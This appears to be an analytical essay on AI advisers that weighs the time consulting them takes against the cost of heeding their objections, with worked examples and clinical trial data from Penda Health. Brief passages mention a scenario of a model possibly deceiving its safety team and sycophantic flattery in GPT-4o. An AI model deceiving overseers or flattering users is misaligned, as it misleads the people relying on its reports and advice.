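# The time it takes to consult an AI adviser and the cost of following its objections

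## AI advisers and the worry that competition punishes caution

An AI adviser is an AI system that comments on a decision but can neither make nor block it. Its principal is the person or organisation that it serves and that makes the decision. A chatbot acts as an AI adviser when a minister pastes in a draft order and asks what could go wrong. So does software that monitors a company's outgoing messages and warns employees before they send a reckless one. Researchers are interested in such systems because they might catch mistakes that better engineering of the AI itself would not prevent. The usual doubt is that a company or government in a race would fall behind if it stopped to consult one.

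### What obedience leaves unsolved

Much of AI safety research concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what the people responsible for it intend. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, asked what would still be dangerous if engineers solved this problem. He described an aligned AI as obedient and faithful. An obedient AI follows the principles, regulations and instructions people give it, in intent as well as wording, and extends them sensibly to new situations. A faithful AI gives its operators an accurate account of its reasoning and actions whenever they probe it. By this definition, an aligned AI need not love humanity and may be perfectly capable of carrying out a harmful instruction.

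An obedient AI can carry out an order well and still cause harm if the order is a mistake. Suppose a transport minister wrongly decides that a bridge can wait another winter for repairs. The AI reschedules the crews promptly and competently, and the bridge may still fall. Because the AI follows the minister's intent, it would probably catch a clerical error in the order, but it wouldn't correct the misjudgement behind it.

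Human subordinates have sometimes blocked such errors. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* describes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a satellite alert of an American missile launch. Protocol required him to report it, but he correctly judged that it was false and did not pass it on. Barak doubts that any government would willingly deploy an AI that disobeyed as Petrov did. An AI adviser is a more modest request, because it questions orders but lets people decide whether to refuse them.

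Barak listed several other dangers that would remain even if AI systems were obedient. AI might help governments watch their citizens, or leave more losers than winners in the short run. Companies might align their systems just well enough to deploy them and discover the bad edge cases too late. Two of the dangers he listed result directly from competition. One is a literal arms race, in which each side has a reason to deploy new weapons before the other, and the other is underinvestment in safety. Barak granted that markets reward some safety work, but they also reward being first. The worst harms are unlikely, slow to appear and expensive even to measure, and they would fall on society at large. He still did not want to eliminate competition, because a company with no close rival could keep its best models in-house and use them to train their successors without exposing them to the outside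 world through a release.

A commenter on the essay thought it plausible that companies in a race would deploy systems they had already caught misbehaving. Barak compared this to software security, where for a long time many companies did only the minimum needed to keep a product from being obviously broken, and where Microsoft made security its highest priority only after huge scandals. He hoped AI companies would not repeat that history. An obedient AI would not prevent them from doing so, because the principal decides whether to skimp on safety.

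### The adviser as a remedy

If the principal's judgement is the weak point, one response is to improve it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents designs for five tools to do this in *Design Sketches* (2026). Two of them are AI advisers in the sense used here.

The first, "deep briefing", works like an expert chief of staff, almost instantly compiling a brief that would now take a team of analysts days. The system starts with a short conversation about the decision and uses the user's email and files to gather context that the user would struggle to put into words. It then looks for historical precedents, works out who has a stake and how much power they hold, generates options and looks for their weak points. The user gets a short document that sets out the main options and trade-offs, marked for confidence, and can expand any part or rerun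 the analysis with different assumptions.

A "guardian angel" runs in the background of mail, chat and documents and, without being asked, checks for common legal, financial, reputational and ethical pitfalls and for signs that the user is tired or hurried. Depending on the severity of what it finds, it may do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning with a detailed analysis. It can optionally alert a trusted third party as well. The warning comes with alternatives that the user can pick with one click, such as rewriting the message, deferring it or asking someone else to review it.

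Forethought offered these sketches as rough research notes. It thought that no part was out of reach, but it expected reliability to be hard to achieve because current models do worse the further a situation is from the standard case. It also said that people will switch off a guardian angel that is often wrong. It suspected that the people with the most to gain from a related coaching tool might be the least likely to use it, and said this would matter for decision-makers in governments and AI companies.

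A later note, Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on a case in which the head of a leading AI company writes that the safety team has found anomalies in a new model. The team can neither prove nor rule out that the model is deceiving them, and recommends pausing development. Two competitors are reportedly close behind and are not pausing. According to the note, an adviser should point out that the reports about rivals might be wrong, ask under what conditions the executive would ever stop, and suggest options between pausing and carrying on, such as publishing the findings, calling the other chief executives or pausing for 90 days with criteria for resuming. The note rated the answers "fairly bad" because they analysed the strategic situation at length and rarely questioned how the executive was making the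 decision. This was one person's reading of a few answers after a couple of days' work, so it shows a weakness in the models of that spring but doesn't measure it.

An adviser that never objects would be worse. TechTarget describes sycophancy as the tendency of an AI system to affirm or flatter the user at the expense of balanced analysis, and traces it to training that rewards the responses users like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it made the model sycophantic. Forethought conceded that market pressure may well favour flattery, but argued that customers do not choose a model by how it behaves in a constitutional crisis, so companies have some freedom to build good conduct into rare, high-stakes cases.

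An adviser that looks only for decisions its user would regret will miss those that harm others without causing regret, however well it is engineered. A company might calculate correctly that cutting a safety test serves its interests, and never regret it. Forethought warned that people "can make endorsed decisions that are bad for the world", but still leaned towards the view that better decisions by people's own lights are good overall. In its April note, Forethought proposes that the AI raise the harm to others as a separate point, say plainly that it is doing so, and in most cases then help anyway, because it is "not a decision-maker".

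### The worry about rivals

The worry is that even if AI advisers work, nobody in a serious contest will be able to use them. In some contests, whoever acts first gets most of the reward. A principal who stops to consult an adviser cannot make a rival do the same, and so acts second whenever the rival doesn't. One pause may be harmless, but a long project involves many decisions, and the delays add up. Over the years, cautious leaders lose customers, staff and influence to less cautious ones, until people who never ask make the most consequential decisions. A conscientious leader who foresees this even has a moral reason not to ask, because it is better to win than to let someone who cares less win. The executive in Forethought's scenario makes part of this argument by adding that the company's safety culture is better than its competitors'.

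The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, has adopted something close to this as policy. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senior leaders that "speed wins" in military AI and that they should regard moving too slowly as a greater danger than fielding imperfectly aligned AI. He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release, and he ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* reports a similar argument from the team favoring rapid acceleration, which held that technological inferiority is the gravest danger and that an imperfect strategy now is therefore better than a perfect one later.

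Hegseth was writing about human procedures, and he doesn't oppose machine advice as such, since one of the memorandum's seven flagship projects develops AI decision support for commanders. But his list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation alongside slow contracting and slow data sharing. *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, published in Inkstick, criticizes the memorandum for treating delays, risk aversion and procedural safeguards alike as liabilities. The criticism points to a real confusion between the time a test takes and the work of fixing what it finds. A one-day test that finds nothing delays a project by a day, but if it finds a fault and anyone acts on the result, the repair has to be done as well.

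The worry about AI advisers conflates two claims, that consulting one takes time and that following its advice puts the user at a disadvantage. Either could be true without the other, and they call for different remedies. A faster adviser would reduce the time spent consulting it but would not shorten a pause it recommends.

### The terms, in an ice-cream shop

Ana owns an ice-cream shop and plans to open a second counter on the first warm Saturday of the year, as does the shop across the street. On Friday morning Ana, the *principal*, asks an AI adviser whether she can run the new freezer off the old wiring. The adviser replies that the circuit may overheat, so she should have an electrician look at it first. This is an *objection*, a warning that a proposed action should be dropped, delayed or changed. No electrician is free until Monday, after the planned opening.

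The *consultation delay* is the time it takes to type the question, get the answer and read it, which here was three minutes. *Review time* is the time people spend investigating and debating an objection, whatever they then decide. Ana and her brother spend an hour on this, arguing at the fuse box. *Heeding* means dropping, delaying or changing the action because of the objection. Ana heeds the warning if she waits until Monday or makes do with a smaller freezer, but not if she listens carefully and still plugs the freezer in on Friday afternoon. The *cost of heeding* is what she loses by not taking the action, or by taking it later or in a weaker form. If she waits, she loses Saturday's takings from the second counter.

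A loss puts a principal at a competitive disadvantage only if its rivals avoid it. If both shops wait for an electrician, both lose a Saturday and neither gains on the other. If only Ana waits, some of her regulars switch to the shop across the street and don't come back. Her loss is an example of a *competitive penalty*, the fall in a principal's chance of winning, or in its share of the gains, relative to rivals who skip the step in question. Consulting an adviser and heeding it have separate penalties, because a rival might not consult one at all, or might consult one and ignore its objections.

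A delay postpones the opening if it holds up the *critical path*, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. Here, the wiring has to be safe before the freezer can run, and the freezer has to run overnight before there is anything to sell. Painting the sign is not part of that chain, so it can be a few hours late without delaying the opening.

If the old wiring would have carried the load, the objection was a *false alarm*, meaning it opposed an action that would have done no harm. The electrician can check this on Monday, but in less clear-cut cases nobody ever finds out whether the action would have done harm. Some false alarms may result from deliberate design. For instance, the model specification in *SIGMA* (2026) directs an AI system to give up a possible benefit rather than risk irreversible harm, and an adviser designed this way may well object to some steps that would have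 turned out fine.

The chance that Ana's stock melts is a *private risk*, because only she would bear the loss. A fire that could reach the flats upstairs is a *shared risk*, since it would also harm people who had no say in her decision. Ana might sincerely endorse a gamble that those neighbours would refuse.

### A developer with six months and one rival

In this example, an AI developer takes the place of the shop. Its project should take six months, from the start of work to the release of a new model. A rival, about equally far along, is building a product for the same customers, and whoever releases first can expect the larger share of them. The developer's management, which is the principal, has an AI adviser with access to its plans and test results. It consults the adviser before consequential steps, such as starting an expensive training run or connecting the model to the company's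 computer systems. The rival takes such steps without consulting anyone.

Partway through, the adviser objects that the new model should not get access to the company's systems until engineers understand why it behaved oddly in tests. Management can grant access at once, grant it after some days of review, or heed the objection by postponing access, restricting it or dropping the idea. If other work can continue during a delay, the release date may hold. The danger might be private, if the worst the model could do is wreck the developer's own code, or shared, if it could reach other people's machines. The rival keeps working throughout, and the developer knows about its progress only from rumour.

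Two comparisons separate the time spent consulting the adviser from the delay caused by following its objections. The first is how much sooner the developer would release its model if it never consulted the adviser. The second is how much sooner it would release the model if it consulted the adviser every time and read every objection but followed none. The first figure can be found in the project's time budget, while the second depends on what the objections require. Estimating how either would change the developer's chance of winning requires a model of the race.

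## The time a consultation takes, and when it can decide a contest

The developer with six months and one rival can estimate what it loses by consulting its adviser. The AI system takes time *q* to produce an answer, and a person takes time *r* to read it. The consultation delay is *q* + *r*, since an adviser with access to the plans doesn't need anyone to type out the question. If the answer contains an objection, people also spend time *v* on review. The probability of an objection is *p*, so the expected review time is *pv*.

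One consultation therefore takes *q* + *r* + *p*·*v* on average. The expected delay to the finishing date, *D*, is the sum of this quantity over the decisions on the critical path:

*D* = Σ (*q* + *r* + *p* · *v*)

Time spent checking decisions off the critical path does not add to the total delay, unless the checks take so long that they hold up the finish.

For the same reason, a check that runs in the background adds no delay. Suppose management settles the plan for a training run on Monday, and the engineers need until Thursday to prepare the data. If the adviser receives the plan on Monday, the consultation takes a few minutes, and someone will have read the answer long before the run could start. In general, consulting the adviser delays a step only if *q* + *r* exceeds the spare time before that step, and then only by the excess.

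A background check can still delay the training run if it produces an objection and the review runs past Thursday. Reading the answers can also cause delay when the schedule has spare time but the reader doesn't. If one chief executive reads every answer, other work that needs her has to wait.

### Two hundred decisions in six months

Suppose the developer makes 200 consequential decisions during the project, all on the critical path. The AI takes 30 seconds to answer, and a manager takes three minutes to read the answer. One answer in twenty contains an objection, and each objection takes two working days to review. Six months is about 130 working days, or 1,040 working hours.

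| Part of the delay | Calculation | Total | Share of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answers | 200 × 30 seconds | 1.7 hours | 0.2% |
| Reading | 200 × 3 minutes | 10 hours | 1% |
| Review of objections | 200 × 5% × 2 days | 20 days | 15% |

An AI adviser answers in seconds, but reading its answers takes six times as long, and review takes sixteen times as long as reading. Review averages 48 minutes per decision across all 200 decisions, although 19 in 20 need none.

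The AI's speed has little effect on the total. An instantaneous adviser would save the developer 1.7 hours, while lowering the rate of objections from 5% to 4% would save four days. A system that works through a long chain of reasoning might need ten minutes per answer instead of 30 seconds, so the 200 answers would take 33 hours, or about four working days. That delay is noticeable, but it is only a fifth of the review time, and the engineers can often do other work while they wait.

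All these inputs are assumptions, and putting every decision on the critical path probably overstates the delay from consulting. If only 50 of the 200 decisions are on that path, each total falls to a quarter. The number of objections also varies by chance. If they arise independently of one another, a project like this will usually see 4 to 16 of them, which means 8 to 32 days of review.

Under this budget, the developer would release its model about a day and a half sooner if it never consulted anyone than if management read each objection and dismissed it on the spot. The difference would be more than four weeks if management reviewed each objection properly, even if it then followed none of them.

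Comparing only the time it takes to ask an adviser with the cost of following its objections leaves out these weeks of review. A faster model wouldn't shorten them, because they pass while engineers rerun tests and managers argue. If management accepts an objection at once, it skips the review and bears only the cost of following the objection.

Management can skip reviewing an adviser's objections, but then the adviser can change only those decisions where the objection is obviously right on first reading. Advice is most useful in doubtful cases, and somebody has to look into those. Review time is therefore an optional part of using an adviser, but one that a serious principal will mostly choose to include.

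For this developer, though, asking and reading together take about 1% of the project's time. The claim that consulting takes almost no time is well supported here, but it is much weaker for contests that last minutes or less.

### Races that last microseconds

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell shares faster than any person could. Part of their profit comes from out-of-date prices. When a stock index moves in Chicago, offers to trade related shares elsewhere briefly stay at the old price. The first firm to accept such an offer makes a profit, unless the firm that posted it cancels it in time. The opportunity is obvious, so who gets it depends mainly on speed.

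Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how fast these races are. Ordinary market data record only the orders that had an effect, so they omit the losers of a race. The economists obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed attempts. For each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, there were on average about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. In the most common kind of race, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The economists estimated the total at stake in the world's share markets at around $5 billion a year.

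A 30-second consultation is three million times as long as a lead of 10 microseconds. Even an adviser that answered in a millisecond would be too slow, since it would take 100 times as long as the lead.

Other markets have similar timescales. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found transactions within microseconds of each other in data from the Chicago exchange operator CME. The paper treats races as the leading explanation but can't confirm this, because the public data leave out failed orders. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracked traders on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance who exploit price differences through a sequence of operations, and timed the gap between the first and second operations. In one type of trade, the largest concentration of volume moved from gaps of 70 to 80 milliseconds to gaps of under 10, probably because competition had increased. The delay from a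 check may therefore be harmless in a market today but decide who wins there within a few years.

An AI adviser would probably find little to question in a single trading race, because the firm made the real decision earlier, when it wrote and switched on its trading program. That work may have taken months, and an adviser could have examined the program then with a delay of minutes. Consulting an adviser about each order would take too long.

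### Missiles and nuclear warnings

Missile defence allows more time than trading, but often not enough to ask anyone. If a ship's radar picks up a missile 30 kilometres away, approaching at one kilometre a second, the captain has 30 seconds. The adviser from the developer's project would take at least that long to give her anything to read. In the hour before the ship enters dangerous waters, she can still ask it when the defences should fire automatically. But a rule she sets in advance covers only the situations she and the adviser thought of, and they may not have considered that an aircraft on the radar could be an airliner that has strayed off course.

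A leader deciding whether to retaliate for a nuclear attack has more time than the captain. Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before the attacking missiles land. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes US policy this way and says it may leave less than 20 minutes to decide. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that launch on warning can cut the time to "mere minutes", but that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in other scenarios.

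If a president has 20 minutes to decide, a 30-second answer uses 2.5% of that time, and three minutes of reading uses another 15%. If she has only six minutes, asking and reading take more than half of them. In either case, she probably has time to ask the adviser but not for a two-day review. If the adviser objects that the warning may be false, nobody has time to investigate, so she can only believe the objection or ignore it.

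Cold War early-warning systems wrongly indicated an attack several times, according to War on the Rocks. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that when Stanislav Petrov distrusted his alert in 1983, the system was reporting five American missiles at its highest level of confidence. An adviser with access only to the same sensors might well have agreed with the alert.

Asking an AI could also save time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that AI tools could give leaders relevant information faster, leaving them more time to decide. If an adviser takes 30 seconds to produce a summary that officers would have needed five minutes to assemble, the consultation has a negative delay, and *q* in the formula should be the difference between the two times. The benefit depends on the quality of the summary, since extra time helps a president little if the summary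 is false. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2025) began a study out of concern that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough, because AI and other new technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy.

A state could avoid the problem of reading time by letting a machine decide. It might want to because, as an article in War on the Rocks explains, a threat to retaliate is more believable if nobody can call it off. A government that reasons this way would object to any chance to reconsider, however brief. The same article warns that computers malfunction and that automating launches would carry substantial risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine, and that the more realistic dangers include arms racing and miscalculation by people. If so, a person will still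 need time to read the adviser's output.

### An agent that asks at every step

AI agents are systems that carry out a task by taking many small actions in a row, such as opening a file, changing a line of code and running a test. A single consultation is short compared with the whole task, but consultations can take a very long time in total if the agent makes them at many steps.

An agent working alone on a programming task of 5,000 steps, at three seconds each, finishes in a little over four hours. If it waits 30 seconds for an adviser's answer before every step, it needs almost 46 hours, eleven times as long. A rival's agent that never consults an adviser would still finish in a little over four hours. Nobody could read all the answers either, since at three minutes each they would take 250 hours.

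Three changes bring the delay down:

- A smaller, faster adviser that answers in one second adds 83 minutes in total, which makes the task a third longer.
- An agent that consults the 30-second adviser only before steps it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a message outside the company, asks far less often. If there are 50 such steps, it loses 25 minutes.
- An agent can carry on while the adviser examines its last few steps, and reverse them if an objection arrives. This is the background check again, and it works only for steps that are reversible.

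Review time is harder to reduce. Suppose people read only the objections, and the adviser objects to one step in a thousand. The task then produces five objections. At two working days each, they would take ten working days to review, for a task the agent could have finished in an afternoon. If the agent can't continue until someone has settled each objection, even that rate is far too high. An adviser that comments on thousands of steps must object much more rarely than one that comments on 200 decisions, or raise objections that people can settle in minutes.

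### What makes these contests different

In all these cases, checking takes about as long as the contest. In trading, a single check can take longer than the contest. In a nuclear alert, one consultation may take up much of the time before the missiles land. The agent's task lasts for hours, but its thousands of consultations together take longer than the task.

A principal can test for this by multiplying the number of consultations on the critical path by the time each one takes, and comparing the total with the length of the contest. The software developer's consultations would take just under 12 hours of a 1,040-hour contest, while the agent's would take nearly 42 hours when the contest lasts only four.

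The comparison is only a rough guide, because a delay changes the winner only if it is longer than the lead. If two developers would otherwise have released their models on the same day, they could swap places because one of them spent 12 hours asking questions. But neither could know this in advance, and such a close finish is unlikely over six months. In the London share races, the usual lead was a few microseconds, so almost any delay would have decided the result.

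### When everyone has to check

If every competitor has to make the same check, none should fall behind by making it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the speed race in trading as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm pays for speed to protect itself and all of them end up bearing the cost. A rule could slow all the firms in such a race together, which no firm can safely do alone.

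The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule of this kind in 2010. Many brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks, which traders called naked access. By one estimate, it made up 38% of the daily volume in US shares. A faulty program could repeat its mistake very quickly. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice the fault, the program has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

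Some of the harm from such accidents falls on the firm that took the risk. Southwest Securities, for example, reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after poor controls let another broker far exceed its credit limits. But such accidents can also harm others. In 2008, mistaken orders from a single participant briefly drove down Google's shares by as much as 93%.

The rule requires brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches the market. The checks must reject orders that would exceed a credit limit, that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. Unlike an AI adviser, they can block an action. They also don't require anyone to read or review anything at the moment of trading, because people have set the limits beforehand. The checks are still comparable to an AI adviser when it comes to delay.

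The SEC conceded that the checks would probably slow trading and reduce its volume. But some brokers had refused to offer naked access because they thought it too dangerous, and the SEC reasoned that unless the checks were compulsory, competition could force them to offer it. The worry about AI advisers is almost exactly the same.

The industry disagreed more about the details than about the principle. *With SEC's "Naked Access" Proposal, Microseconds May Cause Major Controversies* (2010) reports that Wedbush, one of the most active brokers, thought sending customers' orders through the broker's own systems would add "considerable latency". But Wedbush wanted filters on all traders, because otherwise firms would arrange their business to avoid them. Kathleen Casey, an SEC commissioner, was suspicious of calls for a level playing field because, in her experience, they often came from firms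 that were losing market share and wanted the regulator's help.

The checks were fast, at least according to the companies that sold them. A-Team Insight's *Delaying The Inevitable* reported that several large banks claimed their checks added a delay of two or three microseconds, and that one supplier claimed to run more than 20 checks in under a tenth of a microsecond. A delay of two or three microseconds would still matter to a firm if it were the only one checking, because the winner of a London race typically led by only 5 to 10 microseconds.

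### How a shared rule can fall short

A rule that requires everyone to check can still slow some firms more than others. Each broker could build or buy its own system, and A-Team Insight expected smaller firms to have somewhat slower ones. The SEC accepted that its rule might restrict automated trading by some small firms.

NYSE National, a US stock exchange, tried to prevent firms from gaining speed by opting out of its risk checks. Under its proposal, in a filing that the SEC (2023) published, firms could choose whether to set limits in the checks, but every order would pass through them either way. The exchange expected the total added delay to be well under one microsecond. It cited a warning from the trading firm Citadel Securities that if checks slow down only the firms that use them, all firms have a reason to avoid them.

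Hyannis Port Research's *Comment Letter and Petition for Suspension and Disapproval* (2023) opposed this plan. The company was not a neutral critic, because it sells its own risk checks and its customers would have had to bear the exchange's delay on top of their existing one. It argued that the fear of firms skipping checks altogether was unfounded because the law already forbids trading without them.

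Its other complaint, which matters more for AI advisers, was that the exchanges had stripped down their checks to keep the delay tiny. Their test for duplicate orders would fail if a faulty program sent repeated orders for two different shares at once. A test that followed each share separately would catch the fault but take several microseconds. Markets Media reported that others in the industry also doubted the checks, because firms competing on speed will make their controls as quick, and therefore as simple, as they can.

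A duty to consult an AI adviser would be open to the same evasion, since a company could comply by using a very fast adviser that notices almost nothing, or by never reading the answers. Regulators would have to check the quality of the advice as well as whether the company got it. The trading rule's limits on price and size are fairly easy to inspect, yet FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, still finds firms with inadequate controls, according to its *Market Access Rule*.

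Another approach is to make speed less valuable. Samuel Lek, who ran a brokerage, proposed in 2010 that exchanges should treat all orders that arrive within the same second as simultaneous. A firm could then spend half a second on checks without losing its place. Some economists favour frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders over a short interval and processes them together. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that end these races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17% on one measure. Delaying every order by the same amount would not have this effect, because the fastest firm's order would still arrive first.

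### Where no such rule is available

An exchange can enforce a common check because every order has to pass through its computers. A payment network or an online marketplace could similarly require a check on every AI agent that uses it, whichever company built the agent. But an agent that works only inside its owner's systems doesn't pass through a shared system like these, and its owner's rivals can't tell whether it stops to consult an adviser.

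Enemies in a war have no common referee, and the captain's 30 seconds depend on the missile's speed, whatever the other side has promised. Nuclear powers could agree that their leaders will consult before launching, but neither side could verify this during an alert, and the agreement wouldn't slow the missiles. They can do more by changing the situation that creates the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls on them to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A state confident that its weapons would survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning is real, without needing its rival's consent.

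AI developers fall in between. A legislature can bind the companies in its own country, but not a competitor abroad, and even at home a company's consultations happen in private. The developer in the example can manage without a rule about asking, because asking takes a day and a half in six months, or less if the adviser works in the background. The 20 days of review are a larger concern. A law could require the developer's rival to consult an adviser too, but it would be much harder to make the rival spend two days thinking about each objection.

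## What trials of AI advisers measured: delay added and warnings followed

The figures in the developer's time budget are assumptions, including how often the adviser objects and how long people spend on each objection. Measurements exist for more everyday decisions about how to treat patients in primary care. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has twice given an AI adviser to about half of its clinicians while the rest worked without it. Researchers recorded how long visits took and how clinicians responded to the warnings.

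Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then treat patients of every age with every kind of complaint, often with no senior colleague to ask. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe their adviser, AI Consult, as a safety net. It runs inside the electronic patient record. Whenever the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, and moves on to the next, the software sends the notes so far to a language model and displays one of three signals:

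- Green, a tick, means that the model found no concerns.
- Yellow, a bell, means moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red, a pop-up, means a safety-critical problem. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can then leave the decision as it was.

A red alert is therefore an objection that the principal, here the clinician, has to hear but is free not to heed.

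### Why late advice went unused

With an earlier version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button, choose what to get feedback on and read the answer. They used it in only about 60% of visits, and Penda's reviewers found many cases in which clinicians didn't act on correct advice. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes the low uptake to the need to ask for help and the interruption this caused. The 2025 version runs in the background during every visit.

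Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and going back on it was uncomfortable. Running the check as the clinician finished each field gave them a chance to change the plan before telling the patient.

Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o partly for its speed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do better on difficult medical questions, but Penda found that a quick reply mattered more because clinicians could act only on advice that reached them in time. Heavy use slowed the system during the first weeks, and engineers rewrote the software until replies took less than three seconds on average.

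The clinician had no competitor to beat, but those seconds still mattered because a slow answer can make a warning harder to follow, even when the wait itself is harmless. Deleting an antibiotic from the screen is easy if the patient hasn't heard about it yet, but a few minutes later it takes an awkward conversation and perhaps a trip to the pharmacy. The developer in the earlier example faces the same problem if its adviser comments on a training run that has already started.

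An early design caused a smaller delay because it showed nothing when the model found no problem, and clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The green tick showed them that they could carry on.

### Where the extra minutes went

The first study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic, 57 to work with AI Consult and 49 to work without it. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which group a visit belonged to, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

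Their visits also took longer. The median time with the clinician was 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, an increase of about a quarter. If every visit took the median time, a clinician working eight hours without a break would see 29 patients instead of 37.

Clinicians spent very little of this time waiting for the model. It produced between seven and eight responses per visit, so even a clinician who stopped for every one would have waited less than half a minute in total. Visits with few checks took about the same time in both groups, and the gap widened as the number of checks rose. Korom and colleagues infer that the clinicians spent the extra time dealing with the feedback.

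Dealing with feedback can mean reviewing an alert to decide whether it is right, or following it, for example by examining the patient again. The study didn't time these separately. One clinician complained that the tool "takes much time" because it required thorough notes, and the notes did get longer. The few minutes that AI Consult added came mainly from what people did after the answer arrived. This matches the developer's time budget, in which reading and review took far longer than the AI itself.

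### Alerts that clinicians saw and left alone

Penda measured whether clinicians followed warnings by tracking the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. If a clinician fixed the problem, the software ran again and the result usually turned yellow or green. For comparison, Penda ran the same checks silently for the clinicians without AI Consult and recorded the alerts they would have seen.

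At the start, clinicians who could see the alerts left nearly as many problems in place as clinicians who couldn't, with a rate of 35 to 40% in both groups. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so bad advice did not explain the similar rates. OpenAI says many clinicians hadn't realised how important the red alerts were.

Penda responded with a campaign to persuade clinicians to take the alerts seriously. Respected colleagues in each clinic presented cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. Managers told each clinician what proportion of their visits were left in red and how this compared with their peers, and many were surprised. Managers also coached those who were ignoring the alerts. The proportion of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed near 40% among the rest.

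The benefit appeared at about the same time. In the first month, treatment errors were 4% lower with AI Consult and diagnostic errors 6% lower, differences small enough to be due to chance. The reductions of 13% and 16% came afterwards. This timing doesn't establish that heeding the alerts reduced errors, because Penda was also fixing slow and unreliable alerts during that month, but it fits the expectation that alerts help only when clinicians act on them. During the same period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

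Objections also became rarer. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it hardly changed in the other group. The clinicians with AI Consult had apparently learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts. An adviser's early objection rate may therefore overstate how much review it will require later.

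The results warrant caution, partly because OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Those doctors saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller records, so part of the improvement may be better note-taking. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

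### The randomised trial

A smaller trial of patient outcomes followed almost at once in Penda's clinics, with Gates Foundation funding. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and telephoned the patients three and 14 days after the visit.

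In the second study, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes both with and without AI Consult. The middle half of visits took 8 to 17 minutes with it and 7 to 17 without, and a statistical test that the researchers added afterwards suggests that visits with it were very slightly longer. It is unclear why the first study found a gap of more than three minutes. Clinicians may have become quicker at handling the alerts, or the two studies may have timed visits differently. Of the patients asked about the length of their consultation, 95% said it was just right.

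Running the model cost about 4 US cents per patient. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents per patient lower with AI Consult, which more than covered the running cost, but not necessarily the cost of building and maintaining the software.

The trial's main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 without (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. Adjustment can change the direction because the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. In one clinic, 329 patients had a clinician with AI Consult and only 24 had one without. Neither comparison showed a reliable difference. Agweyu and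 colleagues put the plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it would probably have missed a modest benefit.

### What the panel thought of the clinicians' choices

Six experienced Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated 49% definitely safe and appropriate and 42% mostly so. They considered 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and were neutral about the rest. The trial's clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

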